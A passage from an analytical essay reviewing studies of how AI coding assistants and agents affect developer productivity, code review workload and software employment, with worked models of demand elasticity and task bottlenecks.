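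METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

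A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves when developers choose whether to join and which tasks to include. In an invented team of ten developers, each has ten tasks that would take two hours apiece without AI. Two of the developers are enthusiasts who have learned to use agents well, and AI halves their time on every task. For each of the other eight, AI saves 10% of the time on eight tasks and 60% on the two that suit an agent. The enthusiasts refuse to join the trial, and the others leave out the two tasks that suit an agent because they would hate to do them by hand.

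| Included in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten developers, all tasks | 200 | 148 | 26% |
| Without the two enthusiasts | 160 | 128 | 20% |
| Also without the held-back tasks | 128 | 115.2 | 10% |

The trial measures a saving of 10%, but the team's saving is 26%. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI doesn't correct this, because it makes the two groups comparable only among the tasks that developers submitted. A larger sample would just narrow the interval around 10%.

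Some of this probably affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. In the second trial, some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks make work without AI look faster than it was. Developers who did something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the task had taken, so their reported times could be too high or too low.

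At least one bias works in the opposite direction. According to *cyborg evals*, another LessWrong essay, engineers who are used to AI now work more slowly without it than they did before they had it. If so, part of any measured saving comes from lost practice rather than from AI making them faster. I doubt this bias outweighs the one from the missing tasks, but no one has measured it.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much selection could matter. The time saving was about 6% across the whole published dataset, 12% on tasks for which the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the data was missing and that the missing half resembled the most favourable cases, which gave an estimate of 20%. These assumptions were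 deliberately generous, but the true saving could still be higher, because developers may have withheld tasks unlike any in the dataset, such as a job that AI cuts from twenty hours to two.

### Trials of coding agents

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) classifies all earlier productivity studies as tests of code completion or chat. That is a little too broad, since developers in METR's study could already use Cursor's agent in early 2025. But the largest trials, at Microsoft and the two other companies, tested a kind of tool that many developers have since stopped using.

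Newer evidence on agents is more favourable but harder to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Murphy-Hill et al., 2026), a field study at Microsoft, found that developers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's command-line agent went on to merge more pull requests, and that the increase lasted. This is an association, and developers who take up a new tool early may have been about to produce more anyway.

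Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) shows how much random assignment can matter, though its subjects were social scientists who write code for their research, not programmers. Anthropic gave two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen researchers who hadn't yet adopted a coding agent. Over six months they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but they didn't submit or post more papers. Researchers who had adopted agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would have made the tool look considerably better at producing papers.

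The trial may still understate the effects of agents. Six months is short for a research paper, and the control group could also use AI. By the end, 25% of the control group used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of the researchers who had received Claude Code, so Anthropic was largely comparing AI users with other AI users.

METR has responded to the refusals by changing the comparison. In its pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, every participant had eight hours of working time to speed up the same model-training script. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. However, the 1.8 measures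 the gain from one model to the next on one job, not the gain over working by hand.

### Time saved on a task already chosen

In these trials, as in benchmarks, someone had decided what to do before timing began. METR's developers wrote their own task lists and Google's engineers received instructions, so the times don't measure whether the tasks were worth doing.

This matters more as AI gets better, because people change what they work on. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. She still gives half the day to each, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests. There are three ways to say how much AI has helped her:

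- **By her old work.** Four documents and four pull requests used to take 8 hours and now take 6, a gain of 33%.
- **By her new work.** Four documents and eight pull requests would once have taken 12 hours and now take 8, a gain of 50%.
- **By value.** This lies somewhere in between. If the value of her day is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The three measures diverge as AI improves. If a pull request once took five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67%, 200% and 124% respectively. METR calls work a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it cheap, such as building an elaborate dashboard that nobody would have paid for before. Someone who does many Cadillac tasks can show a huge speed-up on new work while producing very little extra value. The ordering also depends on people knowing how much AI speeds up each kind of task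 and dividing their time accordingly, and METR's first trial gives good reason to doubt that they do.

Researchers have tried many other measures. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 in the studies of coding assistants they reviewed, though a typical study used about five. Later maintenance is the gap that worries me most. Peng and colleagues stopped timing when the tests passed, and METR stopped when a reviewer had accepted the change and the developer had made any corrections. In both trials, a change that is quick to write but hard for the next person to understand counts as a saving. *Let the Agent Do It?* also mentions a study in which students with coding agents completed more of their tasks at first but understood the code less well. If professionals respond the same way, they will lose some of the time they save to slower repairs a year later.

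The trials also can't measure headcount, because they follow people who already have the work to do. Even the time saved is modest as a share of the whole job. For the hypothetical developer from the 2023 ratings, the halving test implied that she would save at least nine of her 18 coding hours a week. At the 21% saving in Google's trial, she would save just under four hours, about a tenth of her week, which her employer could use for more features, longer testing or a smaller team. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find that in companies that have adopted assistants and agents, the gains in coding only partly carry over to software output and employment.

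## Why finishing tasks is not the same as replacing a job

A developer who writes code in half the time still has to do the rest of her job, so how much more software she produces depends on how much of her week she spent coding. Whether her employer then keeps as many developers depends on how much more software people buy when it costs less. Economists have a short formula for each effect, but both require numbers that nobody knows very precisely.

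### Speeding up part of a week

Let *s* be the share of working time that a tool affects, and *k* the number of times faster it makes that work. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* hours, so the job as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

When a tool speeds up only one part of a job, the time spent on the rest limits the gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. Suppose coding takes 30% of the week and a tool doubles its speed. An hour's worth of work then takes 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 hours, and 1/0.85 is about 1.18, a gain of 18%. Even if the tool wrote all the code instantly, the other 0.7 hours would remain, so the gain could not exceed 43%.

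A coding share of about 30% matches *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), in which 21 developers reported spending 29% of their week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. Other surveys give much lower figures. For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 6,000 Microsoft developers in the summer of 2024 how they had spent the previous five working days, and 484 answered. They reported spending about 11% of their time coding new features, 12% on meetings and other communication, 9% debugging, 6% designing systems and 5% reviewing colleagues' code, with the rest spread over eleven other activities. Microsoft was running a security drive at the time, which may have lowered the coding share slightly.

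Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two industry surveys that put it at 16% of the week, and a study that puts it above 60% because it includes related work such as debugging. The right definition depends on the tool. The assistants of 2022 mostly sped up typing, but a coding agent also traces faults and runs tests. Those three activities together take up 53% of the week for the 21 developers.

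| Work that the tool speeds up | Share of week | Gain if twice as fast | Gain if ten times as fast | Gain if instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding new features, Microsoft developers | 11% | 6% | 11% | 12% |
| Coding, two industry surveys | 16% | 9% | 17% | 19% |
| Writing code, 21 developers | 29% | 17% | 35% | 41% |
| Writing code, debugging and running tests, same 21 | 53% | 36% | 91% | 113% |
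| Coding in the broadest sense | 60% | 43% | 117% | 150% |

In the first row, it makes almost no difference whether the tool is ten times as fast or instant. Once coding takes little time, a model that only writes code faster therefore adds little, while one that takes over another activity can add a lot. People who disagree about what AI will do to programmers usually disagree about *s*, but most of the published evidence, from benchmarks to randomised trials, is about *k*. The measured values of *k* are also fairly low. The 21% time saving in Google's trial corresponds to a *k* of about 1.27, which makes the whole job only 7% faster if coding takes up 30% of the week.

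The formula assumes that the rest of the week stays the same. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), 100 developers reported spending a median of about three hours a week on code review, and 47% expected that to rise over the next five years, while 23% expected it to fall. If faster coding pushed review from three hours to five in a forty-hour week, the 18% gain would shrink to 11%. Chen and Stratton find in company records that agents do lengthen reviews.

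### From faster work to more or fewer jobs

Let *A* be the gain in productivity (1.18 in the example) and *e* the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that labour is the only cost of making software, that wages stay the same and that competition forces prices down to cost. The price then falls to 1/*A* of its old level, and customers buy *A*^*e* times as much. Each developer produces *A* times as much as before, so the number of developers changes by a factor of

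*A*^*e* / *A* = *A*^(*e* − 1)

When *A* is 1.18, a company with 100 developers shrinks to 92 if *e* is 0.5 and grows to 118 if *e* is 2. If *e* is 1, the work from extra sales takes up all the time saved, and employment doesn't change.

Software companies also pay for servers, offices and salespeople, and faster coding makes none of these cheaper. If labour is 60% of the cost, an 18% gain in productivity cuts the price by 9% instead of 15%, so customers respond less. Each unit of software still needs 15% less labour. The table shows the change in jobs after an 18% gain if the other inputs rise in step with output:

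| Elasticity of demand | Labour is all of the cost | Labour is 60% | Labour is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −8% | −11% | −12% |
| 1 | 0% | −7% | −10% |
| 2 | +18% | +3% | −4% |
| 3 | +38% | +13% | +2% |

For small productivity gains, jobs grow only if the price elasticity of demand is higher than 1 divided by labour's share of cost, which is about 1.7 at a share of 60% and 2.5 at 40%. Heavy spending on AI models lowers labour's share and so raises that threshold further. A seller with few competitors may also keep its price the same and keep the saving. Its sales then don't rise, so it needs 15% fewer developers whatever the elasticity.

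Nobody has a good estimate of *e* for software. The economist James Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, gives some of the figures needed to make one. US software output, adjusted for prices, has grown by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. If all the extra output were a response to lower prices, and prices fell as fast as productivity rose, these figures would imply an elasticity of about 2.4 before 2022 and 1.6 since. Both are probably too high, because smartphones and rising incomes also led people to buy more software. Bessen argues that demand must have grown faster than productivity, since the number of developers went up. This is true, but it follows from his calculating productivity as output divided by the number of developers, so it would be true whatever had caused the growth.

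Bessen also gives the best reason not to assume that past trends will continue. Machines removed most of the labour from weaving in the nineteenth century, yet textile employment grew for over a hundred years because cheap cloth found so many new buyers. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had plenty of clothes, so further price cuts sold little more cloth and employment fell. The price elasticity of demand can therefore stay above 1 for decades and then drop below it. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats the effect of cheaper code on total demand as an open empirical question.

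### Weak links

Steps in a job take time, but they can also go wrong. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*, the qualities of all the steps multiply, so one failed step can ruin the product. If a software release has ten steps that each go right 90% of the time, the whole release goes right 35% of the time. If a language model makes five of the steps perfect, that rises to 59%. A person who then improves one of the other steps from 90% to 99% adds 5.9 percentage points to the release's chance of success, compared with 3.5 before the language model arrived. David Autor, whom *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes on the O-ring model, concludes that better machines for some steps make the remaining human steps more valuable.

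Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also account for how workers use their time. When a machine takes over one step, the worker spends the freed hours on her remaining steps and does them better. Her pay can therefore rise while machines take over part of her job. Gans and Goldfarb argue that exposure scores, which add up task risks linearly, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

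The same dependence can also make automation arrive suddenly, after years of modest results. Gans and Goldfarb find that an employer may gain nothing from automating one step until it automates several together, even if the machines improve smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result from the order of the steps. Suppose a job has six steps of half an hour each, and a person needs ten minutes to check each unbroken run of steps the model does. If the model does the second, fourth and sixth steps, she checks three times and saves an hour. If it does the third, fourth and fifth, she checks once and saves 80 minutes. But a run of three is only worthwhile if the model rarely fails. At 80% reliability per step, all three go right about half the time, and at 95% they go right 86% of the time.

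The economist Charles Jones applies weak links to the whole economy. In a model he built with Christopher Tonetti, the important number is the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how far more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 it can't at all, and the gain is the one from the bottleneck formula. For other values (except exactly 1) the gain becomes

((1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

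Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ well below 1, so output stays finite even with an infinite amount of one task. For software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate a σ of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. With that σ and *s* at 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 19% instead of 18% when coding speed doubles, and a ceiling of 61% instead of 43%. The 43% limit is therefore a little strict, because a team that can produce code very quickly can find some use for more of it, such as trying three designs and keeping the best. The ceiling disappears only if σ is 1 or more.

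In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are more radiologists today, and they are paid more, because they do more than read scans. He argues that automating 75% of an occupation's tasks can raise its wages, while automating all of them lowers wages, as he expects to happen to Uber drivers.

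### Which tasks the machine takes

Two occupations can have the same share of tasks exposed but fare quite differently. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) separates the average exposure of an occupation's tasks from the concentration of that exposure, meaning how much of it falls on just a few tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) illustrate the two extremes. Automatic telephone exchanges did nearly everything operators did and left them no other work to move to. A tool that files expense reports for academic economists takes over one small task, and the economists spend the time saved on research.

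To test this, Hampole and colleagues used résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. They identified the employees who built AI systems at each company, worked out what the systems did, and matched those uses to similarly worded O*NET tasks. Companies choose which jobs to automate, so a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore used differences in AI adoption that came from where companies had historically recruited, since some universities later produced many more AI graduates than others.

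Where average exposure was one standard deviation higher, an occupation's share of its company's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. Where exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5%. Companies that adopted AI also grew faster, and the three effects together changed overall employment little. The data mostly predate ChatGPT and cover AI systems that companies built in-house for narrow purposes. Coding agents are spreading from writing code to debugging, testing and documentation, which raises average exposure and lowers its concentration. In this model, both changes would reduce demand for developers.

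In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson examine how the difficulty of the tasks lost to automation affects employment and pay. They start with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving, which fewer people were qualified to do. From 1980 to 2018, the number of accounting clerks and bookkeepers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their typical hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. Stock and inventory clerks lost their harder tasks and kept the counting and shelving, which almost anyone can do. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations. Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation replaced taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets,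 and there are now many more drivers on lower pay.

For programming, the prediction depends on which part of the job is hard. Writing code is the expert part of a computer programmer's job, so automating it should lower programmers' pay and let more people enter the occupation. For a software developer who settles requirements and designs systems, routine code may be the simpler part, so automating it should raise pay and reduce the number of developers. BLS projects the opposite for employment, with fewer programmers and more developers. The projections may still be consistent with the prediction, because Autor and Thompson also find that occupations shrink when they lose tasks, whether those tasks are hard or easy, and a programmer who loses coding has little other work left.

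Autor and Thompson's model also assumes that the elasticity of demand for an occupation's work is above 1. They acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks might have fallen simply because customers needed only so much accounting. Their evidence on employment also conflicts with a more recent study of job advertisements in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, summarised in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026). Klein Teeselink and Carey find job loss only where automation lowers the expertise a job requires, which is where Autor and Thompson expect growth. Less qualified people may need years to move into an occupation, and recent advertisements would not show that. But the disagreement is a good reason not to base a forecast for programmers on either result.

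Occupations also gain tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) reviews, distinguish automating old tasks from creating new ones that people do better than machines. In Autor and Thompson's data, occupations that gained tasks grew. Developers now write instructions for agents, decide which systems an agent may touch and check what it did, and no exposure score from 2023 includes this work. It's less clear that people will keep these tasks, since some models already check other models' code.

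### Deciding, executing and delivering

The most developed argument that software engineers will keep their jobs comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. It has five premises:

1. Software work consists of deciding what to build, executing it (design and implementation) and delivering it (testing, integration and maintenance). Deciding and delivering both require a deep understanding of the code and the business.
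2. AI has already compressed most of the execution, so instant and perfect execution would change little.
3. Deciding resists automation. Once AI can make a decision, making it no longer gives a company an edge, and people move on to harder decisions.
4. Delivering resists automation because somebody has to answer for the software. Even if models become reliable, societies can keep people accountable through law and shared norms.
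5. Demand for software is elastic and AI doesn't substitute for engineers, so cheaper software means more work for them.

They conclude that no level of AI capability will cause mass layoffs by itself, and they think companies that blame AI for recent layoffs are mostly covering for other problems.

The opposing argument is that deciding and delivering also consist of tasks. Deciding involves reading complaints, interviewing users, comparing costs and drafting a specification. Delivering involves writing tests, reading changes and watching the system after release. Language models can do parts of all of these and are getting better at them. In weak-link models, the slowest step limits output, but that step may not stay slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti assume research improves all tasks alike, although companies have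 strong reasons to aim it at the bottlenecks. He adds that AI in software is coming to resemble a digital worker, whose numbers can grow as fast as companies invest. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a similar objection and expects automation to come earlier than in any of Jones's main scenarios.

Suppose that AI work is instant, labour is the only cost and the elasticity is 1.5. Under the two formulas, when AI can do 60% of the job, productivity is 2.5 times as high and employment is up by 58%. At 90%, productivity is ten times as high and employment has more than tripled. At 100%, employers need no workers. The figures are unrealistic, but they show that employment can rise right up to the point where it collapses. In Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy, growth similarly explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. Both sides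 can therefore accept the same mathematics and rising employment figures, and still disagree about whether the last step will ever be automated.

On the first premise, the surveys of working time show that writing code is a minority of the job, but they don't show that the rest is hard to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this problem, since debugging takes a good deal of time and may well be automated. They therefore rely on engineers' accounts of which work is hard to hand over, and those accounts describe the tools of 2025 and early 2026.

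As evidence for the compression of execution, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Demirer and colleagues, who compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor report that agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but releases of finished software by only 30%, but these figures cover different sets of tools. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. With autonomous agents and autocomplete included, lines of code rose about seventeenfold and releases by 30%. In both cases, the drop-off from code written to software released is even steeper than Narayanan and Kapoor report.

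But that doesn't show that little execution is left to compress. In logged coding-agent sessions that Narayanan and Kapoor also cite, only 44% of the agents' code survived into the developers' saved changes, so people still discarded or rewrote more than half. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October. If people still do a lot of the execution, and Narayanan and Kapoor count design as execution, perfect execution would be a much larger change than they suggest.

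Models currently seem weakest at making decisions. METR judged none of the AI-designed tests in its November update useful, and high-level planning was a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents did. Both results are only weeks old, but we can't infer from them what models will be able to do in two years. The idea that human decisions move to a higher level fits the history of software, which has grown more complex for decades, but it is more about where value lies than how many people a company needs. If AI takes over the choices that occupied ten developers, and the harder choices that remain occupy two, the company still has human decision-makers but eight fewer jobs.

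The need for an accountable person also doesn't determine how many engineers are needed. Good evidence shows that delivering software currently requires people. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, and in the logged sessions, code that developers accepted without supervising the agent introduced security flaws at nine times the human rate. Liability law could keep a person responsible long after models stop making such mistakes, but it doesn't limit how much software one person may be responsible for. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator. A building site with a crane still needs an operator but far fewer people to carry bricks, so whether construction employs more people depends on how much gets built.

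The argument therefore relies heavily on demand for software, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is far from its limit. People can eat only so much, so farm employment fell as food got cheaper, whereas software use has grown to the point that a modern car runs on something like a hundred million lines of code. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for this reasoning to hold: buyers must respond strongly to price, and technology must be a poor substitute for workers. The low σ that Demirer and colleagues estimate supports the second condition for current tools. Their evidence on the first is less encouraging. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown sharply in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them.

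Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention, while businesses have many processes that software could still take over. They also note that most software engineers work at companies that don't sell software. This makes the elasticity more plausible, because such an employer gets the saving directly and can spend it on its own backlog. It also means the marketplaces in Demirer and colleagues' data leave out the software that most engineers write.

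## What company records show about output

Most of the software that businesses write for themselves never reaches an app store, but their logs record when an engineer saves a change, when a colleague approves it and when the finished feature goes live. With enough of these logs, researchers can estimate *pass-through*, the share of a gain in coding speed that later becomes finished software or a change in employment.

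### Before and after adoption at 718 companies

The largest study of this kind is by Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists. Their records come from Jellyfish, which sells companies a tool for tracking their engineers' work. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. It combines personnel data, code saved on GitHub, calendars, records of who used Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code, and tasks tracked in Jira, a program teams use to list their work and mark it done.

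The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so the study can compare earlier adopters with later ones. Suppose one company bought coding agents in March 2025 and a similar one waited until March 2026. If pull requests per engineer rose 30% at the first company during that year and 8% at the second, the study would attribute the difference of about 22 percentage points to the agents. This is valid only if pull requests per engineer would have grown at the same rate at both companies without the agents.

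After companies adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits (saved batches of changes) and opened 23% more pull requests. Assistants that suggest code had smaller effects of 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the effect on commits was statistically significant. These figures average over everyone at a company, including engineers who never opened the tool, so the effect on regular users is probably larger.

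Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting Jira issues, which a team closes once the code is in use, and Jira epics, which are whole features or projects. Neither rose significantly with either kind of tool. For agents, the data ruled out a rise of more than 12%, so at most about half of the increase in pull requests can have turned into finished work. A useful gain, such as 10%, would still fit the data.

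A revised version, dated 14 November, drops some companies and adds data up to August 2026. It covers 655 companies and 445 million events, and its estimated effects are larger. *ITエンジニア雇用、2031年に最大76%減の試算* (山下, 2026), an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia, gives the estimates for twelve months after adoption. The estimates for agents are in addition to any gain from assistants.

| | Assistants, August | Agents, August | Assistants, November | Agents, November |
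|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% | +30.4% | +44.0% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% | +20.9% | +35.7% |
| Issues closed | no clear change | no clear change, at most +12% | −1.5% | +13.7% |
| Epics finished | no clear change | no clear change | +3.4% | +18.0% |

The new estimate for closed issues, 13.7%, is above the old ceiling of 12%, so the 12% should not be treated as a current limit. Woodruff (2026) notes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that Chen and Stratton call the 13.7% borderline. The later data include newer models, and agents may now be helping teams finish more work. Even so, closed issues rose less than half as much as pull requests and less than a third as much as lines of code.

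### Why code volume is a poor measure

The number of lines added can be a misleading measure of output. An engineer who replaces 2,000 lines of duplicated code with 200 has improved the program but added few lines. Accepting an agent's long-winded version of a simple function raises the count without making the program do more. Pull requests are about 18% larger when engineers use AI, mostly because the code is wordier and not because the changes do more, according to Jellyfish's own research, reported by the industry site Platform Engineering (2026).

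Developers can also raise the number of commits or pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. All three counts measure work too early in the process, and *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes counting a change only after it has passed review, testing and security checks and been deployed.

The choice of measure can make an effect look many times larger. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Demirer and colleagues also found a gap between code written and software released for agents.

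Counts of finished work are better but still flawed. If a team goes from one feature in each monthly release to three, its release count doesn't change. Counts of finished issues would also miss growth if the issues were getting bigger, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time didn't change. None of these counts measures whether anyone wanted the software. In the app stores that Demirer and colleagues studied, the share of new apps that failed to find even a modest audience has grown.

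### Code waiting for a reviewer

Chen and Stratton trace much of the lost gain to code review. Before companies adopted agents, a pull request took an average of 3.56 days to be approved and merged. Twelve months after adoption, it took 56.1% longer, or about two more days. The wait for a reviewer to start grew by 59.9%, and the review took 58.5% longer. Reviewers also wrote 38.6% more comments on each change, and a larger share of changes needed revising, which suggests that developers were submitting worse code as well as more of it.

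Hiring more reviewers wouldn't easily clear the queue, because newcomers need time to learn the code, and in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer had worked on that code before. Nearly four-fifths of the companies had bought AI review tools, but those tools wrote only 23.3% of the review comments. By the study's estimate, agents reduced the labour spent on coding by 22.7% and raised the labour spent on review by 43.4%. An engineer who codes for 14 hours a week would save about three hours of coding but spend much of that time reviewing other people's changes.

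The extra reading may be worth it, because the number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff, a software writer, had recently argued that most teams under this kind of pressure approve code without reviewing it carefully, but he withdrew the claim after reading the study. He still cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the data don't include outages.

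### Jobs now and in 2031

Neither of the August employment measures shows a significant change after adoption. For all staff, counted from LinkedIn profiles, the estimate for agents is close to zero, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. For engineers, counted from activity in Jellyfish, the data rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a loss of 12 of every 100 engineers because of agents could have gone undetected. The November version also found no significant change in engineering jobs.

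Chen and Stratton also built a model of software production to estimate what happens once companies adjust their staffing, and ran it forward to 2031. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Scenario | Software output | Engineers | Output per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agents, after companies adjust | +16.1% | −13.2% | 1.3 times |
| 2031, people still do the reviewing | +57.8% | −10.3% | 1.8 times |
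| 2031, review speeds up as fast as coding | +341.4% | −76.2% | 18.5 times |

The 76% in the ITmedia article's headline is a scenario, which 山下 describes as the upper end. The two scenarios for 2031 differ only in what they assume about review. Output levels off if people still have to read the code, because review remains the bottleneck. That limit goes away if AI reviews code as quickly as it writes it.

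The 76% fall in jobs also depends on the model's assumption that demand for software can grow only so much, and the evidence on demand is much weaker than the evidence for the review bottleneck. In the last scenario, output per engineer rises 18.5-fold but customers buy only 4.4 times as much software. If labour is the only cost, that implies an elasticity of demand of about 0.5. With the same technology, an elasticity of 1.5 would give more than four times as many engineers. Bessen's figures for US software since 2022 imply an elasticity of 1.6, though that is probably too high.

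The last scenario also needs more than good AI reviewers. Engineers in the study spend 30% to 40% of their time coding and the rest on review, planning and meetings. If coding and review together took half the week and became instant, while planning and meetings grew in step with output, output per engineer could only double, or perhaps rise two-and-a-half-fold. To reach 18.5 times, planning and meetings must hardly grow as the company produces far more software, or AI must speed them up too. That may happen by 2031.

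### One company's order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured as merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company was already keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so its results are closer to the best case than to the average.

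The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's share of the increase, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, adjusting for changes among colleagues in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and after months of use it was about 1.5 times its old level by April 2026. The remaining growth occurred across all developers at the same time. Some of it may have come from better models or AI reviewers, so AI may have multiplied output by anywhere from 1.5 to 2.09 in total.

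Even the 1.5 figure is uncertain. Two methods designed for staggered adoption give average gains of only 14% and 18%, and neither is significant at the 5% level. Both attribute the steep growth of early 2026 to the time period rather than to adoption, so they probably understate a gain that builds up with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests developers didn't game the public target by splitting work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These are good signs that people did more work, but He and colleagues had no records of finished issues and say their checks don't show what the added code was worth. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than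 tenfold.

Reviewers were also under strain at this company, but it responded differently from the typical Jellyfish customer. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84% of changes, up from 19%. This looks a lot like the rubber-stamping that Woodruff first described. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality, but the reversal rate doesn't measure outages or code that will be hard to maintain.

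AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, also used large, old projects. A bank with thirty-year-old systems would probably gain less than this company did.

### Open-source projects after agents arrived

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied open-source projects rather than companies. It treated a project's first pull request from an agent, mostly in mid-2025, as the date the project adopted agents, and matched each project with similar ones. In 401 projects with no trace of earlier AI tools, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In 117 projects whose developers already used AI code editors, commits rose by 3% and lines added fell by 6%, and neither change was distinguishable from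 zero.

A score for how hard the code is to follow rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%. If the agents caused this, the projects that already used AI got code that was harder to follow and little extra speed. The evidence for those projects is weaker, because there were only 73 comparison projects and complexity was already rising two months before the first agent's pull request, so something else may have contributed. The result is also hard to reconcile with the November estimates from Jellyfish, where agents added 44% more code on top of assistants. Companies pay people to put the tools to use, and their records run to August 2026, nine months longer.

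Projects counted as adopters in such data can be barely using the tool. Raida (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, studied 2,361 popular projects that had accepted or rejected agents' pull requests between May and July 2025. The median project had only one or two such pull requests over the three months. If most adopters barely use a tool, the average effect of adopting it will be close to zero even if it works very well for the few who use it daily. Agarwal and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring at least ten pull requests from agents.

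### What the date of adoption can identify

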